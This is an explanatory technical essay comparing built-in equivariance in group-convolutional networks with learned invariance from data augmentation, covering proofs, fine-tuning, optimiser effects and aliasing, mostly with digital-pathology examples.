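# Built-in equivariance and learned invariance under transfer

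## Symmetry, augmentation and transfer: the background

A neural network that classifies microscope images of tissue assigns each small square image, or patch, a label such as "tumour" or "healthy". Technicians lay the tissue on the glass at any angle, so the orientation of the image is arbitrary, as Lafarge, Bekkers and colleagues explain in *Roto-Translation Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2020). Rotating the image should therefore leave its label unchanged, but ordinary networks do not reliably meet this requirement. When Veeling, Linmans and colleagues rotated and reflected tissue images in *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018), the predictions of standard networks fluctuated erratically.

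Engineers can deal with this in two ways. They can constrain the network's layers so that every possible setting of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) respects the symmetry, which is called built-in equivariance. Or they can train an unconstrained network on rotated copies of the images until its labels hardly depend on orientation, which is called learned invariance.

Veeling and colleagues trained two networks to find tumours in lymph-node slides, one with symmetry under quarter-turns and reflections built in and a comparable one without it. They then transferred both to a set of breast-tissue images too small to train on from scratch. The symmetric network reached an accuracy of 96.1% (plus or minus 3.2 points) and the ordinary one 93.5% (plus or minus 4.7), so the ranges overlap a good deal. The experiment did not measure how sensitive either network was to orientation after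 the transfer. Accuracy cannot show this, because a network can score well on a test set even if its labels for some patches change when the slide is turned.

### Groups, actions and orbits

Mathematicians describe a family of symmetries as a group, which is a set of transformations with a rule for combining them. Combining any two members gives a member of the set. One member, the identity, changes nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. When three members are combined in sequence, the result is the same whichever neighbouring pair is combined first. The standard small example is the set of quarter-turns (rotations by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°), which *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) uses throughout its introduction to groups. A turn of 180° followed by one of 270° gives 450°, which is the same as 90°, and a turn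 of 270° undoes a turn of 90°.

Many natural-looking families of transformations are not groups. The rotations by 0° and 90° do not form a group, because two 90° turns make a 180° turn, which is not in the set. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), a long treatment of symmetry in neural networks, points out that "small distortions" of an image do not form a group either, because enough of them in a row add up to a large one.

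A group in this sense is abstract. What matters for a network is the group's action, meaning what each member does to the data. A quarter-turn acts on an image by moving its pixels around. Take the smallest image that can show this, four pixels with brightness 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row, and turn it clockwise:

| Turn | Top row | Bottom row | Sum of all pixels | Top-left pixel |
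|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 10 | 1 |
| 90° | 3, 1 | 4, 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 180° | 4, 3 | 2, 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 270° | 2, 4 | 1, 3 | 10 | 2 |

These four images form the orbit of the original, the set of all images the group can turn it into. An orbit can be smaller than the group. For example, if an image's four pixels are all equal, its orbit contains only that image.

The right group depends on the task. A tissue sample can lie either way up under the microscope, so the group for slides should include reflections as well as the rotations, which gives eight transformations of a square patch. But reflecting a road sign may change its meaning (the example is again from *Geometric Deep Learning*), so a network built to treat mirror images alike would misread some signs.

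### Invariant answers from equivariant layers

A function f is invariant under a group if transforming its input leaves its output unchanged:

f(gx) = f(x) for every input x and every member g of the group.

In the table, the sum of the pixels is invariant and the top-left pixel is not. A function is equivariant if transforming its input changes its output in a fixed, known way:

f(gx) = g f(x).

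The g on the right acts on outputs, and it may act on them differently than it does on images. If f doubles the brightness of every pixel, the output is another image and g turns it. If f outputs a list of four numbers, one for each direction, g might move every number one place along the list. If the output is a diagnosis, g should leave it unchanged, and the equation reduces to the one for invariance. So invariance is a special case of equivariance, as Cohen and Welling note in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016).

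A tissue classifier needs an invariant output, but making every layer invariant throws away too much information. A linear layer only multiplies pixels by weights and adds up the results. If it is also invariant, it must give the same output for an image as for the average of all the images in its orbit. The four images in the table average to 2.5 in every pixel, so the original pattern is lost. *Geometric Deep Learning* shows that, similarly, a linear layer invariant to every shift of a photograph can use only the photograph's average colour.

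That argument does not apply to non-linear layers, but another does. Cohen and Welling observe that once features are invariant, a network can no longer determine whether they are in the right spatial arrangement. For example, in a cell near the end of division, the chromosomes have separated into two dense bands that face each other and lie roughly parallel. If an inner layer recorded only that two dense bands were present, and not their position or direction, it would give the same output for two unrelated bands at odd angles, and no later layer could recover the difference.

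Equivariant inner layers keep the arrangement, since they pass the direction of each feature on in a form that turns with the image. The network can then discard the direction at the very end with a pooling step, which takes the average or the maximum over all positions and orientations. With two equivariant layers A and B and an invariant pooling step P, the argument takes one line:

P(B(A(gx))) = P(B(g A(x))) = P(g B(A(x))) = P(B(A(x))).

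Each layer carries the transformation g through to its output, until the pooling step removes it. Some tasks require a network without this pooling. For example, a network that outlines the tumour on a slide should be equivariant through its last layer, because the outline has to rotate with the tissue.

### Convolution and augmentation

Most image networks already have one built-in symmetry. Their basic component is convolution, which applies one filter, a small grid of weights, at every position of the image. At each position the layer multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. If x(v) is the brightness at position v and w is the filter, the output at position u is

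(x ⋆ w)(u) = Σ x(v) w(v − u), summed over all positions v.

If the image is shifted by t, the brightness at v becomes x(v − t) and the sum becomes the old output at position u − t. The output therefore also shifts by t, apart from effects at the border of the image. This is true for any values in w, so the symmetry holds before, during and after training.

Convolution is not generally equivariant to rotation. A filter with two weights, −1 on the left and +1 on the right, measures how much brighter each pixel's right-hand neighbour is. On an image that is dark in its left half and bright in its right half, the output is a line of high values down the middle. Turning the image by 90° makes the boundary horizontal, so every pixel matches its right-hand neighbour and the output is zero everywhere. A rotation-equivariant layer would have produced the same line, turned by 90°.

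Cohen and Welling show that filtering a rotated image gives the same result as filtering the original with the filter rotated the opposite way and then rotating the output. A layer containing all four rotated copies of a filter is therefore equivariant, even though no single copy is, because a quarter-turn of the image rotates the copies' outputs and permutes them. A group-equivariant convolutional network (G-CNN) generates the four copies from one set of weights, whereas an ordinary network has to learn each copy separately from data.

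The usual way to make it do so is data augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of the examples. Each time a patch x comes up, the training program picks a random member g of the group and trains the network on gx instead. A diagnosis label stays the same, but if the label is an outline, the program applies g to it too. Augmentation can also be used without labels. Many large pathology models learn by a self-supervised method in which the program makes two altered versions of one patch, often with crops, flips or rotations, and adjusts the weights to make their outputs more similar.

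Augmentation therefore works only through the examples. It trains the network to give the right answer across the orbits of the training images, and any invariance is a by-product of fitting those images. Lafarge and colleagues object that this uses part of the network's capacity on geometry and still doesn't guarantee invariance. There is no guarantee because the layers allow weights that violate the symmetry. Experiments are needed to show whether the invariance is good enough anyway.

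### Pretraining, probing and fine-tuning

Few people who need a tissue classifier now train one from scratch. According to *HERO* (2026), a paper on an image encoder for cancer pathology, large pretrained models have become the standard starting point for clinical-grade applications. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a network learns from a large collection of images, often millions of patches. Transfer means reusing that network on another task.

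For transfer, it helps to think of the network as two parts. The backbone b is the layers that turn an image x into a list of numbers b(x), called its features. The head h is the output layer, which turns the features into class scores, so the full network computes h(b(x)). The old head is usually useless for the new task. For example, a head that scores 31 types of tissue cannot tell two kinds of bowel polyp apart. Engineers therefore replace it with a new head that has random initial weights.

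In a linear probe, engineers freeze the backbone and train only the new head, h(z) = Wz + c, where z stands for the features, W for a grid of weights and c for a list of constants. In full fine-tuning, they train all the weights, including the backbone's. Chen, Foit and colleagues did both with six general-purpose image networks in *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026), using a step size ten times smaller for the backbone than for the head during fine-tuning. Averaged over four tissue datasets, balanced accuracy (the share of correct answers in each class, averaged over the classes) was 71.5% with linear probes and 79.9% with fine-tuning. Gains of this size are one reason people fine-tune, but they also do it for purposes other than learning a new diagnosis. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes the further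 training of ten pathology models to make their features less sensitive to differences between medical centres, such as staining and scanners.

Whether replacing the head can affect a model's invariance depends on the backbone. If the backbone b is exactly invariant, so that b(gx) = b(x), then h(b(gx)) = h(b(x)) for any new head h, including a linear probe. If the backbone is only approximately invariant, rotating a patch shifts its features slightly, and the predicted label changes when that shift carries them across the new head's decision boundary.

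Studies of pathology models support this. In *Are the Latent Representations of Foundation Models for Pathology Invariant to Rotation?* (2024), Elphick, Turajlic and Yang rotated patches in steps of 15° and compared the features of twelve pretrained models. The features changed significantly less in the models whose pretraining had included rotations. But Chen and colleagues found that the features of pathology models as a group were hardly more stable than those of general-purpose networks. The average similarity between the eight views of a patch was 0.953 for pathology models and 0.942 for general-purpose networks, where 1 means that the features all point in the same direction. The pathology models' labels were still more stable, because their features lay farther from the decision boundaries. That stability depends on both the backbone and the head. A new task requires a new head with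 new boundaries, and there is no general reason to expect the features to lie as far from them.

### Three questions about a symmetry

"Does the network respect the symmetry?" runs together several things that can come apart.

**Is the symmetry exact?** The equation f(gx) = f(x) may hold for every image and every g, or only for most of them. Chen and colleagues compared the label for a single view of a patch with the label after averaging the network's outputs over all eight rotations and reflections. With linear probes, the two labels agreed for an average of 97.0% of patches for pathology models and 91.2% for general-purpose models. These figures slightly overstate the models' invariance, since a patch can pass the comparison in one orientation and fail it in another.

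Learned invariance may not extend to data unlike the training data. A network might be almost perfectly invariant on slides from the hospital that supplied its training images, but much less so on slides from a different scanner or of a tissue it has never processed. Veeling and colleagues warn that equivariance learned on training data may fail to generalise even to an ordinary test set. In principle, built-in symmetry does extend to unfamiliar data. Lippmann and Hamprecht state in their tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) that it stays exact in regions of the input space that training never explored.

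Fine-tuning can change the weights that produce a learned invariance. Suppose the new images come from a laboratory that always mounts its samples in the same orientation, and the engineers turn off random rotations. Nothing in the new training then rewards invariance, and if orientation happens to correlate with the diagnosis, training will reward the network for using it. Chen and colleagues kept random rotations and reflections on throughout fine-tuning, so their results don't show what would happen in that case.

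Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. An invariance can be nearly exact on familiar slides but disappear after a week of fine-tuning, or it can be rough from the start and remain just as rough afterwards.

Developers train language models to behave safely, for example to refuse a dangerous request however the user words it. This behaviour, too, has to hold up on unfamiliar inputs and through further training. How much can comparing built-in and learned symmetry help them predict whether it will?

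## Why a group convolution stays equivariant whatever its weights

A G-CNN gets its symmetry from the way it makes its filters. In an ordinary convolutional layer, a 3 × 3 filter has nine trainable numbers. The quarter-turn layer that Cohen and Welling introduced stores the same nine numbers, but it turns the grid three times to make three more filters and applies all four. If the digits 1 to 9 label the nine weights, the filters look like this:

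| Turn | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 |
| 90° | 7, 4, 1 | 8, 5, 2 | 9, 6, 3 |
| 180° | 9, 8, 7 | 6, 5, 4 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 270° | 3, 6, 9 | 2, 5, 8 | 1, 4, 7 |

The four filters have 36 entries but only nine trainable numbers, each used in all four filters. Reusing a trainable number in this way is called weight tying. When training changes weight 1, the change appears in a different corner of each filter. The program rebuilds the filters from the nine stored numbers whenever it runs the layer, so the copies always match. Turning a filter only means reading its entries in a different order, which takes almost no computation. Cohen and Welling estimate that the whole layer takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary layer with four times as many filters.

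The layer turns one image into four maps, one from each orientation of the filter. Suppose weight 5 is −1, weight 6 is +1 and the rest are 0. The first filter then subtracts each pixel's brightness from that of its right-hand neighbour, and the three rotated copies do the same with the neighbours below, to the left and above. If the image is dark on the left and bright on the right, the 0° map has a vertical line of positive values at the boundary, and the 180° map has a line of negative values beside it. The other two maps are zero.

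When the image is turned 90° clockwise, the dark half is on top. The positive line is now horizontal and appears in the 90° map, and the negative line moves from the 180° map to the 270° map. Every map turns with the image and moves forward one place in the cycle, with the last map moving to first place.

### The proof by substitution

This happens for every image and every filter. To prove it, let g stand for any movement of the image made up of a quarter-turn (or no turn) followed by a shift of whole pixels, and let g⁻¹ be the movement that undoes it. Moving an image x by g brings to position v the brightness that used to be at g⁻¹v, so

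(gx)(v) = x(g⁻¹v).

The layer's output has one value for each g:

(x ⋆ w)(g) = Σ x(v) w(g⁻¹v), summed over all positions v.

If g is a pure shift by u, then g⁻¹v is v − u and the formula is ordinary convolution. If g also includes a quarter-turn, w(g⁻¹v) is the turned copy of the filter, placed at u. The values for all the g with a 90° turn make up the 90° map, and the values for each of the other three rotations make up the other three maps in the same way.

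Suppose someone moves the image by h before it enters the layer. The output at g becomes

((hx) ⋆ w)(g) = Σ x(h⁻¹v) w(g⁻¹v).

Now substitute v = hv′. As v′ runs over all the positions, so does hv′, because h only moves positions around. The sum therefore contains the same terms in a different order:

Σ x(v′) w(g⁻¹hv′) = Σ x(v′) w((h⁻¹g)⁻¹v′) = (x ⋆ w)(h⁻¹g).

The new output at g is the old output at h⁻¹g, which is the old output moved by h. If h is a quarter-turn, each value in the new 90° map comes from the old 0° map, at the position that the turn carries to the new one. The maps therefore turn and cycle, as in the edge example.

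The proof does not depend on the values of w. It requires that h rearranges the positions and that the movements form a group. The symmetry therefore holds before, during and after training, including any later fine-tuning, as it does for ordinary convolution. The proof also assumes an infinite grid, so image borders and layers that skip pixels can introduce errors.

### Deeper layers, non-linearities and pooling

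The second layer receives four maps instead of one image, so each of its filters has four slices of nine weights, or 36 free parameters. Rotating a filter means rotating each slice and shifting it one place along the cycle of orientations, which is also how the maps change when the image rotates. The proof is the same as before, except that the sum runs over both positions and orientations.

These deeper filters can respond to a particular arrangement of features. In a dividing cell, for example, the inner edges of the two chromosome bands have opposite orientations and are a certain distance apart. One filter can combine an edge from the 0° map with an edge from the 180° map at that distance, and its rotated copies detect the same pattern whichever way the cell lies.

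Between these layers, a network applies a non-linear function to each number, typically ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. This preserves equivariance because turning the image only moves numbers to other places in the maps, and applying ReLU before or after the move gives the same result. Layers also usually add a trainable constant, called a bias, to each map. Cohen and Welling point out that the four maps from one filter have to share a single bias. If each map had its own, training could set them to different values, and the layer would no longer be equivariant.

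Pooling then removes the orientation in two steps. Taking the maximum of the four maps at each position leaves a single map, which turns with the image but no longer cycles. Taking the maximum or average over all positions of that map leaves a number that doesn't change when the image turns. A network that labels each patch needs both steps, but one that outlines a tumour needs only the first. The tumour classifier of Veeling and colleagues follows this design, with maps in groups of eight because it also handles reflections.

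Cohen and Welling tested whether it matters at which layer a network discards orientation. On randomly rotated handwritten digits, an ordinary convolutional network misclassified 5.03% of the test images. A version that pooled over the four orientations after every layer misclassified 3.21%, and one that kept a separate map for each orientation until the last convolutional layer misclassified 2.28%. The three networks had about the same number of trainable weights. Both symmetric versions give an image the same label after a quarter-turn, so the difference in their error rates comes from the information that early pooling discards.

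### Equivariant layers form a subspace

The same reasoning applies to layers that are not convolutions. Apart from its bias, any linear layer is a matrix W that multiplies a list of input numbers. Each symmetry g also acts on the list as a matrix, and the layer is equivariant if

W g = g W for every g in the group.

A matrix W is equivariant if Wg = gW for every transformation g in the group. (When inputs and outputs transform differently, the two g's are different matrices.) If two matrices satisfy this condition, so does their sum, because (W₁ + W₂)g = gW₁ + gW₂ = g(W₁ + W₂). Any multiple of a solution is also a solution. The equivariant matrices therefore form a linear subspace of the space of all matrices, like a plane through the origin in three-dimensional space.

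The subspace usually has far fewer dimensions than the space that contains it. A layer that turns a 28 × 28 image into four maps of the same size corresponds to a matrix with about 2.5 million entries. In the quarter-turn layer, nine weights determine all of these entries, most of which are zero.

The smallest useful example has two inputs that may be swapped, such as readings from two interchangeable sensors. Swapping the inputs should swap the outputs. Write a general 2 × 2 matrix as [[a, b], [c, d]], with the top row first. Swapping the inputs before applying it exchanges its columns, and swapping the outputs afterwards exchanges its rows. The two results are [[b, a], [d, c]] and [[c, d], [a, b]], which are equal only if c = b and d = a. The equivariant matrices are therefore those of the form

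W = [[a, b], [b, a]],

a two-dimensional subspace of a four-dimensional space.

An engineer can put a layer in this subspace in two ways. The first is to store only a and b and build the matrix from them, which makes the symmetry intrinsic because every pair of values gives an equivariant matrix. The second is to store four independent numbers and choose equivariant starting values for them, which makes the layer only initialised as equivariant. Before training, the two layers compute exactly the same function.

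The two layers differ after one training step. Suppose both start at a = 1, b = 0, which makes W the identity matrix, and train on a single example, x = (1, 0) with target (0, 0). The loss is half the squared error. Gradient descent subtracts from each weight its gradient (the rate at which the loss rises with that weight) times a step size, here 0.1.

The tied layer's output is (a, b), so the loss is ½(a² + b²) and its gradient is (a, b), which here equals (1, 0). The step takes a from 1 to 0.9 and leaves b at 0, so the matrix becomes [[0.9, 0], [0, 0.9]], which still has the required form.

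In the free matrix, only the top-left entry contributes to the error on this example, so only that entry changes, giving [[0.9, 0], [0, 1]]. The input (1, 0) now gives (0.9, 0), but the swapped input (0, 1) gives (0, 1) instead of (0, 0.9), so the symmetry is lost after a single step.

This happened because the data contained (1, 0) without its swapped partner. The tied layer trained on the same lopsided data, but it uses the number a in both corners, so whatever it learns about one input applies equally to the other. Slides that all have the same orientation are lopsided data too, but fine-tuning a G-CNN on them cannot make its layers less equivariant, for the same reason.

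The drift also occurs in larger networks. Nordenfors and Flinth (*Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, 2025) copied the weights of rotation-equivariant networks into unconstrained ones and added a little random noise. They then trained the copies on unrotated images of handwritten digits, penalising the weights for their distance from the equivariant subspace. The weights still drifted considerably at a penalty strength of 1 but stayed close to the subspace at 100. A tied network needs no penalty because its weights cannot leave the subspace.

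The difference matters when engineers convert a model to another format. Someone could save a trained G-CNN as an ordinary convolutional network by storing all four copies of each filter as separate weights. The saved model would give the same outputs as the original, but fine-tuning could change each copy independently, so the model might not stay equivariant.

### From quarter-turns to continuous rotation

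Larger groups need more turned copies of each filter, which takes more computation. Turns in steps of 15° need 24 copies, and continuous rotation would need infinitely many. Lippmann and Hamprecht explain that in three dimensions, apart from groups that essentially only turn things in a plane, the only finite groups of rotations are the symmetries of the Platonic solids, such as the cube and the icosahedron. Engineers therefore can't approach full three-dimensional rotation by choosing ever finer finite groups.

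Cohen and Welling's later paper, *Steerable CNNs* (2016), addresses the computational demands with a more general theory. Instead of one number per orientation, a steerable network can store something like an arrow at each position, and a rule for how the arrow's components change under rotation. The designers restrict the filters to those consistent with the rule.

A layer that acts on arrows shows how this works. Suppose it takes two arrows in three-dimensional space, v₁ and v₂, and outputs weighted sums of them such as m₁v₁ + m₂v₂. For any rotation R,

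m₁(Rv₁) + m₂(Rv₂) = R(m₁v₁ + m₂v₂),

so rotating the inputs rotates the output, whatever the weights. With two arrows in and two out, a free matrix would have 36 entries. This layer has four weights, because it has to multiply all three components of an arrow by the same number.

Non-linear functions cause more trouble here than in a G-CNN. A rotation mixes the components of an arrow instead of moving them to new places, so applying ReLU to each component breaks the symmetry. In an example from Lippmann and Hamprecht, ReLU doesn't change the arrow (1, 1), so applying ReLU and then turning the result by 180° gives (−1, −1). Turning the arrow first gives (−1, −1), which ReLU then maps to (0, 0). A common remedy is a gate, which can lengthen, shorten or remove the whole arrow by multiplying it by a number that doesn't depend on orientation.

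A network built from equivariant linear layers and non-linearities is itself equivariant. It stays equivariant whatever its weights only if every step is equivariant for all values of its own weights, so one unconstrained layer in the middle removes the guarantee.

The constraint can also be tighter than the symmetry requires. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) uses arrow layers of this kind and describes such a case. In the plane, turning every arrow by 90° commutes with all other rotations, so it is equivariant, but a layer that can only take weighted sums of arrows cannot do this. Such a layer therefore covers only part of the equivariant subspace.

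### Can the optimiser break the symmetry?

The swap example used plain gradient descent, but most networks train with an optimiser that processes the gradient before updating the weights. Lau and Su (2026), in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*, warn that popular optimisers ignore the symmetries of the weights they adjust. They mainly criticise Adam and variants such as AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

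Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. At each step, it moves the weight by a step size η times the first average divided by the square root of the second. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) On the first step, the two averages amount to the gradient and its square, so every weight with a non-zero gradient moves by almost exactly η, regardless of the gradient's size.

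If two weights form a vector with gradient (1, 0), Adam moves them by −η(1, 0). In coordinates turned by 30°, the same gradient is (0.87, 0.5). A rotation-equivariant rule would then move the weights by −η(0.87, 0.5), but Adam moves them by −η(1, 1), which lies along a line at 45° instead of 30°. Plain gradient descent doesn't have this problem, because its step is a fixed multiple of the gradient and turns with it. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) describes one published remedy, VectorAdam, which uses a single scaling factor for each vector instead of one per component.

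Lau and Su study symmetries of the weights, which are different from symmetries of the input such as turning a slide. Two sets of weights can compute the same function, for instance if one lists the network's internal units in a different order. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) analyses an easily calculated case, in which a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. The pairs (1, 1) and (2, ½) both multiply the input by 1. If both gradients are positive and the step size is 0.1, Adam's first step lowers every weight by 0.1. The first network then multiplies its input by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the second by 1.9 × 0.4 = 0.76, so they no longer compute the same function.

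Lau and Su present their work as complementary to equivariant architectures. In their language-model pretraining experiments, optimisers matched to each layer's symmetry reached a lower validation loss than AdamW. Wang asks whether the same defect could harm an equivariant network, with Adam moving the weights slightly further out of the equivariant subspace at each step.

Training can't break the equivariance of an intrinsically constrained layer. In the swap example, whatever steps Adam or another optimiser takes for a and b, the program still builds the matrix as [[a, b], [b, a]] from the new values, and every matrix of that form is equivariant. Likewise, a group-convolution layer is equivariant for any values of the nine numbers in its filter, and the arrow layer for any values of its four weights. A badly chosen step size or mislabelled training data may ruin the network's accuracy,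 but its layers remain equivariant.

The choice of optimiser still affects which equivariant function the network learns. A tied weight's gradient is the sum of contributions from every place the weight appears, which changes the size of its steps. *Equivariance Breaks the Learning Rate* (2026) examines how this weight sharing affects optimiser updates. It also cites a result that, under particular conditions, the geometry of an equivariant network's weights can prevent training from finding the best solution.

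Wang tested the argument on a constrained network that predicts how a cloud of three-dimensional points will move. The residual, which measures equivariance error, is the largest difference in any output number between moving the prediction and predicting from the moved input. After training, it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ with a combination of AdamW and Muon (an optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole), 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ with Adam, and 8.9 × 10⁻⁷ with plain gradient descent on small batches (SGD). An unconstrained network trained with Adam had a residual of 0.665. The constrained network's residuals were no larger than before training, so they come from rounding error rather than a gradual loss of symmetry.

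Wang ran the experiment on a laptop, from a single random starting point, with networks for three-dimensional rotation rather than G-CNNs. In a separate comparison over five starting points, the constrained network's residual never exceeded 3.8 × 10⁻⁵, while the unconstrained network's never fell below 4.3. The small scale matters less than it usually would, because the algebra already rules out any drift. The measurement adds evidence that the code implements the algebra correctly.

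Wang also trained a free 6 × 6 matrix, which started out equivariant, on data with slightly noisy labels. After 3,000 steps, its distance from the equivariant subspace (the square root of the summed squared differences in the weights) was 0.015 with Adam, about three times the 0.0052 with SGD. For the constrained arrow layer, trained on the same data, the distance was exactly zero with both optimisers.

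These distances are small partly because the test made it easy for the free matrix to stay near the equivariant subspace. The correct answer was equivariant and the inputs pointed in all directions equally, so only the noise in the labels moved the matrix away from the subspace. Without that noise, even Adam brought the matrix back. Staying in the subspace is much harder in the swap example, where one-sided data move the free matrix out at the first step.

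Whether Adam is worse than SGD for a free network should also depend on the group. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) notes that Adam respects any symmetry that only reorders the weights or changes their signs, and *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) argues that Adam does not respect symmetries that mix the weights. A quarter-turn of a filter only reorders its nine entries, as the table of filters shows, so Adam's rule should cause no trouble there, but it could for a 30° rotation, which mixes the components of an arrow.

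An experiment in *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) does not fit this neatly. It used networks whose weights are probability distributions instead of single numbers, and trained them on pictures of clothing in all four orientations. At some point during training, the researchers made the weights symmetric under quarter-turns and then left them free. In the most successful version, they trained a narrow network first and filled a wider one with turned copies of its filters. With SGD, 96.3% to 96.8% of the wider network's predictions matched the most common answer across an image's four orientations, compared with 92.7% for a network that started from random weights. But with AdamW, networks made symmetric earlier, and so left free for longer, ended up less equivariant.

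Dong and colleagues attribute this to AdamW rescaling each weight separately. That can't be the whole explanation, because quarter-turns only reorder the weights. Noise is a likelier cause, since a small batch of training images will rarely contain all four orientations of each picture. Individual gradients therefore point slightly out of the subspace even if their average does not, and AdamW's rescaling can enlarge those small components. Wang's free matrix drifted under noisy labels in much the same way.

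## Where built-in symmetry fails in practice

The proof that a group convolution is equivariant holds for any weights, but it assumes that the layer computes an output at every position of an infinite grid and that the movement carries every pixel exactly onto another. Real networks skip positions to save computation, and real images have edges. A slide can shift by half a pixel or turn by 30°, which does not carry pixels onto pixels. Any of these can make a G-CNN's equivariance inexact, even though its filters stay tied.

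### Skipped positions

Most image networks shrink their feature maps with depth, which can break shift equivariance. A layer with stride 2 computes its output only at every second position, and max pooling typically keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example. Pooling the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts by one place, every pair contains a 1 and the result is 1, 1, 1, 1, which is not a shifted version of the first result.

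A layer of stride 2 handles a shift by two places exactly, because the shift moves whole pairs. Each further layer of stride 2 doubles the smallest shift that the network can handle exactly. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, calculate that only one in 3,600 two-dimensional shifts should leave the output of one widely used network exactly unchanged, because its strides multiply to 60. They also shifted photographs by one pixel and found that the top label changed for up to 30% of them, depending on the network and on how they framed the photographs.

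For quarter-turns, the size of the image matters. Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, consider max pooling with 2 × 2 blocks on a 5 × 5 image. The blocks cover the first four rows and columns and leave out the last of each. After a clockwise quarter-turn, the old bottom row is the left column, so the layer now reads pixels it used to ignore. It ignores the old top row instead. For an image of width i, a filter of width k and a stride s, the layer is exactly equivariant to quarter-turns only if

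(i − k) mod s = 0,

which means that the last block ends exactly at the edge of the image. Here 5 − 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2. Every layer in the network has to meet the condition.

Edixhoven and colleagues then checked whether training can exploit the gap. They built a tiny G-CNN with filters of width 3 and stride 2, pooled its output over all positions and orientations, and trained it to distinguish an image from a copy rotated by 90°, which an invariant network cannot do. The network separated the two perfectly when the image was 32 × 32, but not at all when it was 33 × 33.

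Training directly rewarded that network for breaking the symmetry, but a larger quarter-turn G-CNN also broke it during ordinary training on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The researchers tracked an equivariance error during training, based on the squared differences between the maps of a turned image and the turned maps of the original. The error fell in most of the network, but in the last stage it rose above its level with random weights.

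Most photographs are upright, so a network can benefit from using orientation. The error in the final layer also rose on PatchCamelyon, the lymph-node dataset of Veeling and colleagues, which is harder to explain because orientation there is arbitrary. Edixhoven and colleagues report a decrease on this dataset in one sentence, but a rise in the figure caption and the conclusion. They suggest that the network may be exploiting unknown biases in the data. The network may also be memorising, since a finite training set contains most patches in only one orientation.

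To measure the effect of the inexactness, they compared exact and inexact versions of the same G-CNNs that differed only in input size. They tested each network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, first with the images as supplied and then in all four orientations.

| Dataset | Test images | Ordinary network | Inexact G-CNN | Exact G-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | as supplied | 93.2% | 94.8% | 93.4% |
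| CIFAR-10 | four orientations | 52.7% | 79.2% | 93.4% |
| ImageNet | as supplied | 70.0% | 72.5% | 72.6% |
| ImageNet | four orientations | 48.1% | 60.0% | 72.6% |
| PatchCamelyon | as supplied | 85.4% | 87.5% | 87.4% |
| PatchCamelyon | four orientations | 82.4% | 86.7% | 87.4% |

The exact network has the same accuracy in both rows for each dataset, as it must. The inexact network loses 12 to 16 points on turned photographs, though it still does far better than the ordinary network. On tissue patches it loses less than a point, about as much as results vary between training runs. An inexact G-CNN that does well on data that already contain every orientation can therefore still fail on data that don't.

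### Detail too fine for the grid

Skipping positions interferes with shift equivariance because of aliasing, in which detail too fine for the sampling grid appears as false coarse detail. Aliasing also makes wheels in films seem to spin backwards. A wheel that makes five-eighths of a turn clockwise between frames looks the same in every frame as one that makes three-eighths of a turn anticlockwise.

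When a pattern of stripes repeats five times across an image and a layer samples it at eight evenly spaced points, the pattern advances by 5/8 of a cycle between samples. This gives the same values as going back by 3/8, so the samples match those of a pattern with frequency −3, where the minus sign means that the cycle runs backwards. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) give the general rule in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*. The rule is to divide the frequency by the number of samples, keep the remainder, and subtract the number of samples from it if it is more than half that number. With eight samples, frequencies below 4 stay as they are, 5 becomes −3 and 6 becomes −2.

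Equivariance requires the same result whether the image is shifted before or after sampling. If the image is shifted by a tenth of its width before sampling, the five-cycle pattern lags by 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 of a cycle. If it is shifted after sampling, the stored pattern has frequency −3, so it lags by −3 × 0.1 = −0.3 of a cycle. The two results differ by 0.8 of a cycle. The original stripes would lag by −0.3 of a cycle if they had moved by −0.06 of the width, so shifting after sampling moves this component by 0.6 of the shift in the wrong direction.

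The difference, in cycles, is always eight times the shift, in image widths. When the image shifts by exactly one sample, or an eighth of its width, the difference is one whole cycle and has no effect. Aliasing therefore does harm only when a shift falls between samples, but such shifts are common inside a network. For example, after one layer of stride 2, a one-pixel shift of the image becomes a half-sample shift of the feature map.

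Non-linear functions cause aliasing even without a stride. ReLU cuts off the lower half of a smooth wave and leaves sharp corners, which only higher frequencies can produce. If the wave has three cycles across eight samples, ReLU adds a six-cycle component (among others), which appears as frequency −2. ReLU is still exactly equivariant to quarter-turns and whole-pixel shifts, but not to a half-pixel shift or a 30° rotation. Gruver and colleagues measured pretrained networks layer by layer and found that non-linearities were a major source of equivariance error.

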